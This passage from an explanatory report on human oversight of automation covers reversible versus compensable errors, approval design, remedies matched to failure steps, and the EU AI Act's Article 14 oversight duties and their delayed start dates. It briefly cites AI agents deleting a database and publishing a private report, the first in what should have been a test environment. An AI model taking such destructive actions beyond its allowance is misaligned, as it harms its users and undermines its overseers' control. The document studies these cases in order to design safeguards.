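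The argument for checkpoints and undo is based on incidents and on how these features work, because the studies of agents did not test how well people use them.

### Reversing and compensating

Most serious errors have some effects that the operator can reverse and others that the operator can only compensate for:

| Wrong action | What the operator can reverse | What the operator can only compensate for |
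|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a backup | The loss of data saved in the backup | Newer work, and the time customers spent without the service |
| An agent publishes a private report | The public link | Copies that people have already made |
| A trading system buys unwanted shares | The holding, by selling the shares | Any money lost on the sale |
| A pump gives too much of a sedative | The drug's effect, if an antidote works in time | Harm from the time the patient was not breathing properly |

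The distinction between actions that are easy to reverse and those that aren't can help a designer decide where to ask for approval. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, 195 of which a person could easily reverse. If the agent asks about all 200, the reviewer will probably be approving by habit by the time the important ones arrive. If it carries out the reversible ones and asks only about the other five, the reviewer has time to read each properly. This depends on someone classifying the requests correctly. PocketOS's agent, for example, was working in what should have been a test environment, where a deletion would normally be harmless.

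An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If a company erases its backups after 30 days, deleted data can be restored only within that period. An antidote may work only if given within ten minutes. A display showing the time left would help the operator decide whether to look for the cause first or reverse the action immediately.

### Matching the remedy to the step

A remedy helps most at the step where recovery would otherwise fail. The accidents failed at different steps:

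| Step | Example | Suitable remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The Tempe driver was looking at her phone | Alerts, shorter periods of monitoring, and experience of failures in training |
| Explaining | The Air Transat crew mistook a leak for a computer fault | Displays that show the automation's actions and check its data, and practice with similar faults |
| Correcting | MCAS kept repeating a movement that the pilots had countered | Controls that take priority, limits on repetition, and manual practice |
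| No time for any of these | The first Qantas dive threw passengers against the ceiling before the crew could respond | Checks before the action, caps on its size, and physical protection |

Some remedies allow the operator to skip a step. For example, Knight Capital could have told its staff to disconnect the system whenever unexplained positions passed a certain size. Such a rule needs a safe way to stop the system. Stopping also costs money whenever the positions turn out to be legitimate, so the firm would have to decide in advance how many unnecessary stops it could accept.

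Remedies can also work against each other. An approval step meant to prevent wrong actions adds to the workload of the person who must notice other errors. A cap that stops a pump can create a new emergency if nobody is free to take over. Designers therefore need to test remedies together. The FAA standard requires tests of the complete system in normal operation and in failure, with representative users in a realistic setting.

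### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so a coding agent does not qualify merely because it can delete a database. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to adopt, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

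As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

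When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. There are now two starting dates:

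| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate route, under which the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

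Article 14 covers noticing, explaining and correcting errors, as well as the danger that stopping a system can itself create. For a pump that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, a safe state might be a steady infusion at the last rate a nurse approved, with an alarm to call the nurse back. But the article sets no minimum time for an operator to respond and no success rate that operators must reach. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection by itself, since some people follow wrong advice even after opening the evidence against it. A regulator could still use the word "effectively" in the article to ask for tests in which nurses must stop a wrong infusion in time.
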